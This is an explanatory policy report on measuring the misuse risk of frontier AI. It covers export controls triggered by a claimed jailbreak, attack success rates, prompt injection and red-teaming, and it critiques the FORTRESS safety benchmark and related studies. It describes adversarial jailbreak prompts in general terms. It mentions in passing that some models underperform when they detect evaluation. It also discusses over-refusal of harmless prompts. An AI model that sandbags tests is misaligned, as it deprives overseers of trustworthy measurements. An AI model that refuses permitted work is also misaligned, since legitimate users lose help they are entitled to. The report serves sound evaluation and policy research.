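# Measuring the misuse risk of frontier AI models for policymakers

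## What officials have to decide and what a useful measure would tell them

The misuse risk of an AI model is the expected harm from people who deliberately use it to do damage, for example to break into computer networks or to get help with a biological or chemical weapon. It excludes accidents and any harm a model might do in pursuit of its own aims. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which can write software, explain laboratory procedures and work through long tasks with little supervision. These skills are useful to both a hospital's IT department and an extortion gang, so a list of a model's capabilities is not enough to determine its misuse risk.

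Governments have to act on some estimate of misuse risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which models improve within months but evidence about harm arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. According to the report, companies and governments already base decisions about releasing models partly on test results, although the tests vary greatly in quality.

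### The decisions and who takes them

The most drastic decision is to restrict a model. In the United States, the Commerce Secretary can try to do this through export controls. On 12 June 2026, three days after the AI company Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5. The controls covered every location abroad and every foreign national inside the country. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. The Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken a model (found an input that gets it to comply with a request its protections should block), according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. Newsday (2026) called the order the government's most significant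 step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export control law because it restricted the mere use of a model.

The controls lasted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew them, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A claimed jailbreak is weak evidence for a decision of that size. To weigh it, an official would want to know how reliably the jailbreak worked, how much dangerous help it produced when it did, and whether a criminal could have got the same help from another model that stayed online.

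A milder option is to ask developers for access to a model before its public release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as "covered", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models cross it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before the first outside partners receive the model. In August, DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA had taken a key role in this voluntary programme.

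Heads of cyber agencies decide when to warn the companies that run power grids, water systems and hospitals. On 15 April 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned organisations in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that frontier models can "reportedly" cut the time needed to find a software weakness and build an attack on it from months to hours. On 22 June, the agency heads of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months." To decide what to fix first, an operator who reads such a warning needs some idea of which attacks have become easier, and by how much.

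Legislatures provide the money for defences. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress pay important non-profits to find and patch flaws, and that utilities get tools, funds and technical help. It also proposes that the government consult companies that know the most advanced models when it sets a baseline for the software it buys. Because of misuse risk, agency technology chiefs and contracting officers have to ask whether ordinary software will withstand attackers who have AI and, when they buy an AI model, whether its protections are good enough for the job. A published score such as FORTRESS, which grades models on national-security misuse, has obvious appeal for answering the second question.

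### From capability to harm

Several steps lie between a model and harm to a victim, and a test usually covers one of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review from the University of Oxford and partner institutions, gives an example from cybercrime. A gang with moderate resources wants to extort small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. AI can gather the targets' email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. Each task then takes less expertise and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money.

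The first link is the model's capability. Capability evaluations measure this, often with the model's protections switched off so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule.

Safeguards are anything that stops a model from helping with harmful requests. According to GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, developers apply them by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model further afterwards, monitoring its use and controlling who gets access. A safeguard evaluation measures how well these protections hold against people trying to misuse the model. One method is red-teaming, in which people or an automated system act as the adversary and look for weaknesses. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red-teamers can adapt to the system they are testing. But Bengio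 and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on the team's members, their instructions and the number of rounds they get, and that finding no weaknesses does not show that the risk is low.

Safeguard tests commonly yield an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that produce a response graded as harmful. If a model produces a harmful response on one attempt in ten, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same model therefore has a success rate of 10% per attempt and about 65% per request when each request is tried ten times. Bengio and colleagues chart the rate of success within ten attempts for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. The rates that developers reported for major models released between May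 2024 and August 2025 fell over time but stayed relatively high.

When there are thousands of responses to grade, another AI model, called the judge, usually grades them using written instructions and a rubric. A rubric that counts any relevant answer as harmful gives a higher rate of harmful responses than one that counts only answers with usable detail.

Safeguards matter much less for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can retrain the model not to refuse requests, no company monitors their accounts, and the developer can't recall the model after release. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model mainly delays misuse. CyberScoop drew the same conclusion after the Five Eyes warning, observing that capabilities restricted at first often become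 freely available later.

Misuse risk also depends on who is using the model. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Researchers measure it by giving one group the model and comparing its results with those of a group without it. Laws and treaties limit what anyone may try with weapons, so researchers often substitute a similar but harmless task. Uplift differs between people. A novice may gain a lot from a basic explanation that an expert already knows, while only an expert may be able to use advanced help or notice when it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mostly speeds up attackers who already have expertise or mostly brings in newcomers.

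Some steps in misusing a model require more than advice. A person with instructions for a pathogen still needs material and a working laboratory, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders. An extortionist still has to get past a firm's defences and collect the payment.

A model can be riskier on one link and less risky on another, as an invented example shows. Model A is very capable and has strong safeguards, and its developer runs it on its own servers. Model B is a less capable open-weight model that no longer refuses any request. In one year, 1,000 novices and 100 skilled criminals each make one serious attempt to extort a firm. Without AI, 2% of the novices and 30% of the skilled criminals would succeed.

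| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who get help past the safeguards | 5% | 100% |
| Novices who succeed once they have help | 20% | 6% |
| Skilled criminals who get help past the safeguards | 50% | 100% |
| Skilled criminals who succeed once they have help | 60% | 32% |
| Extra successful attacks by novices | 9 | 40 |
| Extra successful attacks by skilled criminals | 15 | 2 |
| Extra losses, at $100,000 per novice attack and $1 million per skilled attack | $15.9 million | $6 million |

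The number of extra attacks equals the number of people, times the share who get help, times the increase in their success rate. For novices with Model A, that is 1,000 × 0.05 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 9.

A capability evaluation would rank A as the more dangerous model, while a safeguard evaluation would rank B higher. B causes more additional attacks, 42 against 24, but A causes more than twice the additional damage because it helps the few people who go after large targets. An official worried about a wave of amateur crime could reasonably restrict B, and one worried about professional gangs could reasonably restrict A. If half of the victims had kept offline backups and lost nothing, the losses would drop to about $8 million for A and $3 million for B, so spending on defence changes the totals but not the order.

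The effect of a release also depends on what attackers can already use. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If every attacker already had Model B, releasing Model A would add 21 successful attacks instead of 24. That adjustment is small, but it would be large if A were only slightly better than B. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little marginal risk, can add up to a substantial increase.

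### What a measure has to offer

Official bodies and policy researchers have asked for most of the properties that would make a measure useful for these decisions, usually while describing what current tests lack.

To compare models, officials need results from the same test, run the same way on each. Companies' safety frameworks do not provide that. Among those that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical", Anthropic uses numbered safety levels and NVIDIA gives scores from one to five, and the definitions of these labels differ. Even a shared benchmark can mislead. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that testers may allow a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have, and that results shift with small differences in prompting and implementation. Researchers have examined the effect of such differences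 by swapping the prompts and graders of five benchmarks.

A score also has to connect to a stated threat that specifies who attacks what and which part of the work the model does for them. Ziosi and colleagues write that capability assessments on their own "cannot express risk" because they measure only what a model can do. One remedy they describe comes from Murray and colleagues, who pick representative attack scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, and estimate how each event would go without AI. They then use benchmark scores as rough indicators of how AI changes each event and combine the results statistically. Barrett and colleagues have applied this approach to nine models of cyber risk. It relies on expert guesses where data are missing, which is most of the estimate for rare and severe attacks, but it produces a quantity that a budget committee can use.

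An official deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know its absolute level of risk. A ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between two products, but it can't tell the official whether all the models ranked are too dangerous or all are harmless. Bengio and colleagues note that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, while AI companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative thresholds for risk. The EU and California have both written thresholds for AI models into law, in different ways. Stating a model's score as a percentage of what human experts achieve on the same tasks is a partial substitute for an absolute level, because it ties the scale to something outside the set of models.

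Risk scores should be reported with their uncertainty. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Its tests had not shown definitively that the model had reached the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would. A single score would have hidden the uncertainty behind that decision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when officials use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. Putting cyber and biological scores on the same 0 to 100 scale encourages officials to use them in these ways.

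The need for speed conflicts with several of these demands. Assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*. The executive order allows at most 30 days for early access, and Lutnick acted within three days of a release. Realistic evaluations with enough qualified participants are slow and expensive, as Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge. Officials will probably have to use a quick proxy first and correct it when the slower study is finished. This works only if somebody has checked how well the proxy predicts the study's results.

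A useful measure has to resist gaming by both developers and models. A developer may choose and pay the outside assessor, set the scope and hold a veto over publication, an arrangement Ziosi and colleagues trace through the early history of AI audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the executive order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already work with the agencies concerned and do not depend on developers' money. Models can also distort results. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed when evaluated. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model on them, but it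 also keeps outsiders from checking the test. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that the administration had still not published its framework and that the range of models it covers was unclear.

The test should cover the system that people can use. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks concentrate on what models can do and pay less systematic attention to configuration, access and setting. A jailbreak that works on the bare model may fail against a consumer app's filters, but those filters don't apply to customers who connect to the model another way. Users can modify an open-weight model, so the test should also cover the versions they could make. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI retrained versions of them as an attacker might and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability.

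Finally, stronger safeguards may make a system less useful. Testers measure over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that a model turns away. Bengio and colleagues mention that action against suspicious accounts can also hinder legitimate safety research. In cyber security, safeguards can get in the way of defenders, since an engineer at a water utility who asks a model to find flaws in the control software is making much the same request as an intruder. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate for the same version of the model.

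## FORTRESS, a published score for national-security misuse

FORTRESS (Frontier Risk Evaluation for National Security and Public Safety) is a benchmark that scores how much AI models help people who want to misuse them for weapons, terrorism or crime. Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and evaluations for AI developers and governments, published it in June 2025. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) wrote that they released it to give policymakers and researchers "a clear understanding of models' potential risks".

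It is a safeguard evaluation, unlike the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how much a model knows about virology.

### The prompts and rubrics

The benchmark has 500 public adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Scale AI keeps another 510 private so that developers can't train their models on them. The public prompts fall into three domains, each based on US and international law.

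| Domain | Prompts | Subjects | Some of the laws behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) | 180 | The weapons in the domain's name | Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, US Atomic Energy Act |
| Political violence and terrorism | 132 | Terrorism, riots, illegal weapons | US laws on support for terrorists, Arms Trade Treaty |
| Criminal and financial activities | 188 | Trafficking and smuggling, fraud, privacy violations and scams | US racketeering law, UN convention on organised crime |

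Knight and colleagues used the laws to choose subjects. A response that scores as harmful doesn't necessarily break any of them.

FORTRESS leaves out offensive cyber operations. The reasons given for such exclusions include the difficulty of setting an objective risk threshold that an automated grader could apply, and of separating malicious uses from legitimate ones. Although FORTRESS covers phishing under scams, an official can't infer from a low score that a model is of little use to hackers. Concern about that use led to the executive order of June 2026 and the Five Eyes warning.

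Scale AI's red-teamers wrote the prompts between 24 March and 18 April 2025. They tried requests on models from several developers until they got a harmful answer, and a second expert reviewed each prompt. For each adversarial prompt, the red-teamer also wrote a harmless one on the same topic. One pair is about the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston, where the adversarial prompt is a request to explain how the robbers would defeat modern security systems and the harmless one is a request for only the history.

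Each adversarial prompt has its own rubric of four to seven yes/no questions, such as whether the response names specific chemical precursors for explosives. The questions are meant to identify help that a criminal could not easily find elsewhere. Scale AI tested the rubrics on sample responses, reworded ambiguous questions and discarded the 60 rubrics on which human and AI graders agreed least.

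### Computing the score

Three AI models act as judges: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge answers every question in the rubric, and the majority answer counts. A response's harm score is the percentage of questions with a majority yes. The average risk score (ARS) is the mean harm score over all N prompts, and lower is better:

ARS = (1/N) × Σ 100 × (majority yes answers for prompt i ÷ questions for prompt i)

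The over-refusal score (ORS) is the percentage of the harmless twins that a model refuses, and again lower is better. A single cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, classifies each response as a refusal or not.

Suppose a model responds to three prompts as follows.

| Prompt | Questions | Majority yes | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Chemical weapon | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Biological weapon (refused) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

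The ARS is (100 + 40 + 0) / 3 = 46.7. FORTRESS gives each prompt the same weight, however long its rubric is. Pooling all the questions would instead give 6 out of 15, or 40%.

Now suppose the model had refused the fraud prompt and answered the biological one in full. Its ARS would still be 46.7, although most officials would find this model much more alarming. Only 30 of the 500 public prompts are biological, so a model's ARS would rise by just 6 points if it went from refusing them all to answering them all in full. For anyone worried mainly about pandemics, the score for the biological prompts is a better place to start.

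The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A model with an ARS of 40 might satisfy two questions out of five on every prompt, or it might answer 200 prompts in full and refuse the other 300. An attacker may never get enough to act on in the first case, but gets a complete answer two times in five in the second. An official would need both the average and the share of responses above some harm score to tell the two cases apart.

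### How precise the score is

A different set of 500 prompts would give a somewhat different ARS. How different depends on how much harm scores vary from prompt to prompt, which can be estimated from Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS*, a version of the benchmark in an open test library that the UK government hosts. Its maintainers ran GPT-4.1 mini on the 132 political-violence prompts and got an ARS of 58.5 with a standard error of 3.6. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, so the standard deviation was about 3.6 × √132 ≈ 41 points. With 40 as a round figure, the sampling errors are:

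- for all 500 prompts, 40 / √500 ≈ 1.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±3.5
- for the 30 biological prompts, 40 / √30 ≈ 7.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±14

An overall ARS of 60 therefore means roughly 56 to 64, and a biological score of 60 means 46 to 74. If the errors in two models' scores were independent, the scores would have to differ by about 5 points overall, or 20 on biology, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The real margins for comparisons are probably smaller, because the models answer the same prompts, and a prompt that elicits a harmful answer from one often does so from the other. Margins are also smaller for models that refuse nearly everything, because their harm scores vary less.

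Some of the paper's findings about single categories look weak because they rest on so few prompts. Knight and colleagues call biology a difficult area for most models and cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology score of 70.16. The two versions of that model scored 60.40 and 66.29 overall, so the gap is well within the margin of error for 30 prompts. They also praise o3 for an ARS of 3.57 on illegal weapons, but that category has only nine prompts, so one more complete answer would add 11 points.

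### The 2025 results

Knight and colleagues tested 26 models. These are some of their results, which are now of historical interest.

| Model | ARS | ORS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o3 | 17.20 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 26.45 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.28 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50.30 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (later version) | 66.29 | 1.4 |
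| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6 |

The paper's abstract gives DeepSeek-R1's ORS as 0.06, and Knight and colleagues repeat the figure in the summary on Scale AI's website. It must be a misprint, because one refusal in 500 prompts is 0.2%, which makes 0.2 the smallest possible score above zero. The 0.6 in the results table corresponds to three refusals.

Models with a low ARS tended to have a high ORS. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest ARS but refused 109 of the 500 harmless prompts, including more than a quarter of those on CBRNE subjects. That would be a serious nuisance for an emergency planner or a chemistry teacher. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused far fewer harmless prompts but had a much higher ARS. The trade-off isn't fixed, however, because Claude 4 Opus in its thinking mode did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both scores.

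Perhaps the most important number for policy is the score for an attacker who can use every model. Knight and colleagues took the highest harm score that any of the 26 models received on each prompt, then averaged these maxima to get 89.0, compared with 78.05 for DeepSeek-R1 alone. The combined risk can be much higher than that of any single model because models answer different harmful prompts. If one model answers only the first of two prompts and another answers only the second, each has an ARS of 50, but an attacker with access to both models gets both answers, for a score of 100.

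This limits what a government can achieve by acting on single models. Strengthening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards would have done almost nothing to stop an attacker who could use DeepSeek-R1. If a government had banned DeepSeek-R1, and could somehow recall an open-weight model, attackers would still have had at least Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its risk score of 66.29. A restriction reduces misuse only to the extent that the remaining models refuse the same requests. Other models' scores matter less to an agency choosing a chatbot for its own staff, because the agency is responsible for the product it buys.

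Part of the increase from 78 to 89 may come simply from having 26 attempts. A model's answers and their grades vary between runs, so taking the best of 26 answers from a single model would also raise its score. A fair comparison would give the attacker 26 attempts with DeepSeek-R1 alone. The ordinary ARS doesn't count what an attacker could gain by asking again.

### Are the grades reliable?

Knight and colleagues found 89.05% agreement between the panel's grades and those of human graders. The humans agreed with 92.03% of the panel's yes answers (its precision), and the panel agreed with 93.94% of the humans' yes answers (its recall).

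These figures are less reassuring than they look, because humans answered yes to most of the questions. If t is that share, the panel wrongly answered no to about 0.061t of all questions and wrongly answered yes to about 0.081t. These errors must add up to the 10.95% disagreement, so t is about 0.77, presumably because many of the graded responses came from successful jailbreaks. A judge that always said yes would have agreed with the humans 77% of the time. These numbers also imply that the panel said yes to about 27% of the questions that humans answered no. The rate must be much lower for plain refusals, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have scored 14, but evasive and partial answers may well be graded too harshly.

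The FORTRESS paper doesn't specify the judges' instructions, as Inspect Evals points out. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on how one judge's instructions were worded. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the experiment on five benchmarks, likewise found that changing the grader tended to shift results more than changing the prompts. The wording should matter less for FORTRESS, because its judges answer narrow questions instead of rating harmfulness in general. Inspect Evals' maintainers had to write their own instructions, and their score of 58.5 for GPT-4.1 mini came close to the paper's 59.40. This is good evidence that the score holds up under different instructions, but only for one model in one domain.

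The judges were also among the models tested, so a judge might be lenient with answers in its own style, or miss the same dangers when grading that it misses when answering. Knight and colleagues say they chose judges from three companies to reduce this bias, and since the majority decides, no judge can pass its own answers alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the bottom, which suggests that being a judge didn't help it much. The direct test would be to regrade each judge's answers without its vote.

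The rubrics give credit for dangerous-looking content even when it is wrong. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that none of 24 top-scoring responses lost any rubric credit after their content was falsified. A model that confidently gives useless instructions can therefore get the same ARS as one that gives working instructions.

### Are the prompts fair?

FORTRESS selected prompts that red-teamers had made work on at least one model. An ARS of 40 is therefore not the success rate of ordinary criminals, whose requests haven't been selected this way. The selection could also distort the ranking, since a prompt developed against one company's model may work especially well on that company's other models.

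Knight and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and tried to spread its effects evenly across developers. About a fifth of their test interactions were with models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and another fifth were with models from other developers. They also report that five open-weight models they hadn't used when developing the prompts scored between 22.65 and 78.05, much like the rest. They take this as a sign of minimal bias, meaning that the prompts weren't merely exploiting quirks of the models the red-teamers had practised on. But two of the five were Llama models from Meta, whose other models the red-teamers had used, and the range of scores could be similar even with considerable bias for or against any one model.

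All the prompts are single messages, whereas a real attacker can ask follow-up questions, break a plan into innocent-looking parts or change approach after a refusal. Knight and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also concede that their red-teamers lack the specialist knowledge of malicious actors. The team included people with backgrounds in medicine, computer science, journalism and literature, and some with advanced knowledge of explosives. The red-teamers could judge whether a response looked like actionable help, but FORTRESS includes no experiment to measure uplift.

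Scale AI has a commercial interest in this kind of testing. Its *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) urges the US government to commission evaluations from third-party evaluators, whom it calls the "backbone" of a new framework. In the same post, the company describes its work with leading model developers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, and the Korean and British governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* mentions that Scale AI has also collaborated with the US Defense Department on testing. Scale AI thus works both for companies whose models it ranks and for governments that might act on the ranking.

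This is a reason to check its results. Anyone can read the 500 publicly released prompts and rubrics and run them again, but outsiders can't do this with the private ones.

### The leaderboard in December 2026

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard had 96 entries in early December 2026. GPT 6.2 Astra had an ARS of 13.43, Gemini 4 Neon 14.24 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.60, each plus or minus 1.35 to 1.92 points. Two recent Chinese models scored somewhat higher, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 18.65 and Qwen 3.8 Max at 21.25. The lowest score on the board was 5.78. Google's models have changed the most, from 61.68 for the later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 14.24 for Gemini 4 Neon.

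The leaderboard's scores for older models differ slightly from the paper's. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has an ARS of 74.39 and an ORS of 0.49 on the leaderboard. A note on the September 2025 version of Scale AI's *Fortress* attributed the scores to the public prompts only, while the main text mentioned both prompt sets. Using both sets fits the numbers better, because 0.49% isn't possible with 500 prompts, but five refusals in 1,010 would be 0.495%. Scores from the paper and the leaderboard shouldn't be mixed in the same comparison.

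It is hard to say how much of the improvement reflects better protection, because developers have had the public prompts since June 2025 and could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Separate scores for the public and private prompts would help settle this, since a model that had merely learned the public prompts should score worse on the private ones.

The leaderboard's treatment of filters is a more serious flaw. Some developers' systems block a prompt before the model can respond. Scale AI gives a blocked adversarial prompt a harm score of 0, which is reasonable, but it doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A system that blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect 0 on both scores, which the ORS was supposed to prevent. Until the rule changes, buyers should ask how many harmless prompts each system blocked.

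Models with similar ARS values can also pose different risks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has an ARS of 12.96 on the leaderboard, about the same as GPT 6.2 Astra's. The newer model is far more capable, so when its safeguards fail, an attacker may get much better help. The rubrics were written in 2025 to detect particular harmful content and don't add points for a model's greater capability.

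### The Korean-English version

In October 2025, Scale AI signed a memorandum with the Korea AI Safety Institute on joint benchmarks and policy work to inform how South Korea implements its AI Basic Act (Scale AI, 2025). A team from the two organisations then extended the benchmark to 1,235 tasks in *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026). They took 739 tasks from FORTRESS, wrote 496 new ones and added a fourth domain, the leakage of sensitive military and infrastructure information.

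They wanted to separate the effect of language from that of setting. For each of the 670 tasks that mention particular places or institutions, they made four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean). The other 565 tasks needed only an English and a Korean version.

Lee and colleagues also replaced the ARS with a score that accounts for severity. Each rubric question has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, following risk tiers set by Korean policy experts, and a response's score is the weight of its yes answers as a percentage of the rubric's total weight. If a rubric has two questions weighted 1 and 3, a response that satisfies only the first gets 25 and one that satisfies only the second gets 75, whereas both would get 50 under the ARS. This solves the weighting problem within each rubric but not between rubrics. Each rubric is still scaled to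 100, so a complete answer on fraud counts as much as a complete answer on a nerve agent.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge but refused to grade more than a fifth of the material. The team compared all 2,024 possible panels of three from 24 judge configurations and chose HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2. This panel had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.831 against human graders, compared with 0.930 for the original FORTRESS panel. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that the original figure overstated how well that panel graded.

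Across 14 models, the severity-weighted scores ranged from about 6 to 51, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the lowest. Switching from English to Korean lowered scores by about 10 points on average, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered them by about 4. Lee and colleagues had expected the Korean versions to get past safeguards more easily. Part of the drop came from general caution, since models also refused more harmless prompts in Korean, in some cases up to twice as many.

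The team then removed the jailbreak wording and had the models answer the bare requests. Average compliance was 9.6%. The closed models were still more cautious in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but the five international open models were now less cautious in Korean, by 6.0 points. So these open models had appeared safer in Korean because the jailbreaks worked less well after translation. This is the best available evidence that the choice of prompts affects FORTRESS scores. A Korean official who relied on the jailbreak results alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about open models. It is unknown whether the same happens in other languages.

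### Who uses FORTRESS

There is no public record of a law, a government decision or a large laboratory's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that relies on a FORTRESS score. The Korean institute's work on ROK-FORTRESS and the UK-hosted test version show official interest, but neither is a decision based on the results. Researchers use the FORTRESS prompts, for instance in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026).

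Writer, a smaller developer that sells business software, used FORTRESS to assess Palmyra x6, a model it built on the open model GLM-5.2. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 minus the ARS, so that higher is better. Converted back, Palmyra x6 had an ARS of 33.0 with the standing instructions that Writer adds to every request and 44.6 without them, compared with 41.6 for GLM-5.2. Its ORS was 3.6 with the instructions and 2.6 without. An agency buying the model should therefore ask for the score of the configuration it will use. It can't compare these scores with Scale AI's leaderboard, because Writer used a single, different judge, GPT-5.6-Luna.

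## An experiment that swapped the prompts and graders of five benchmarks

Writer and Scale AI used different judges to grade answers to the FORTRESS prompts, so part of any gap between their scores may come from the judges rather than the models. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Emaan Bilal Khan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT measured how large such effects can be by testing every combination of the prompts and graders from five safety benchmarks.

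Each benchmark consists of a set of harmful prompts and a scorer, which is a judge with a rating scale and a cutoff at which a response counts as unsafe. The five scorers check for different evidence, which an official could easily miss because all five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies.

| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
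|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% | 97% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 57% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | 21% | 45% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 20% | 12% |
| HEx-PHI | A rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking the policy | Average rating 2.5 | 29% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell gave all five sets of prompts to 13 open-weight models and had all five scorers grade the answers, making 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once, and every scorer graded that same answer, so disagreements between scorers can't come from chance variation in what the models wrote.

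### How much the scorer matters

The last column of the table shows that, on identical answers, the ForbiddenQuestions scorer gave an unsafe rate of 97% and the JailbreakBench scorer gave 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer flagged nearly everything that looked like an answer, even with the other benchmarks' prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left this scorer out when they compared models because it gave almost every model the same score.

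An official can't correct for the differences between benchmarks with a conversion factor, because the same change of prompts can move their scores in opposite directions. When the ForbiddenQuestions prompts replaced each grader's own, HarmEval's unsafe rate fell from 57% to 35%, while StrongREJECT's rose from 21% to 45%.

To find out whether scorers or prompts matter more, Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed one and kept the other fixed, then calculated the standard deviation of the unsafe rate. The median was 15.5 percentage points when they changed the scorer and 9.9 when they changed the prompts. For comparison, the four lower rates in the table's last column, from 12% to 45%, have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. They call it "suggestive rather than conclusive".

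When the prompts changed, results from JailbreakBench's scorer had an average standard deviation of only about 6 points, compared with 14 for HarmEval's and StrongREJECT's. A strict requirement for specific harmful details seems to give more consistent results across prompts than a broad question about ethical concerns, which is a point in favour of the narrow yes/no questions in FORTRESS. The scorers disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's prompts, which its developers had filtered for toxic wording, and least about answers to StrongREJECT's, whose developers had chosen requests with specific, checkable answers.

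### Which rankings changed

A buyer may care less about a model's exact score than about whether it is safer than a competitor. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore ranked the 13 models under each combination of prompts and grader. The top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse were always among the four least safe.

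Models in the middle of the rankings moved the most. One that its developer had trained further for finance ranged over nine places, and another financial model and a medical one ranged over six each. This is partly because models with similar scores change places after a small shift. The movement is still a problem for buyers, because a bank regulator or a hospital might be considering specialised models like these, and a different benchmark could reverse the choice.

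### The validity test

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested validity with a method that Campbell and Fiske published in a psychology journal in 1959. Suppose two exam boards each set exams in mathematics and history. If both mathematics exams measure mathematical ability, students' ranks on one board's mathematics exam should be closer to their ranks on the other board's mathematics exam than to their ranks on the first board's history exam. If they are closer to the history ranks, the exams may mostly measure how well students cope with that board's style.

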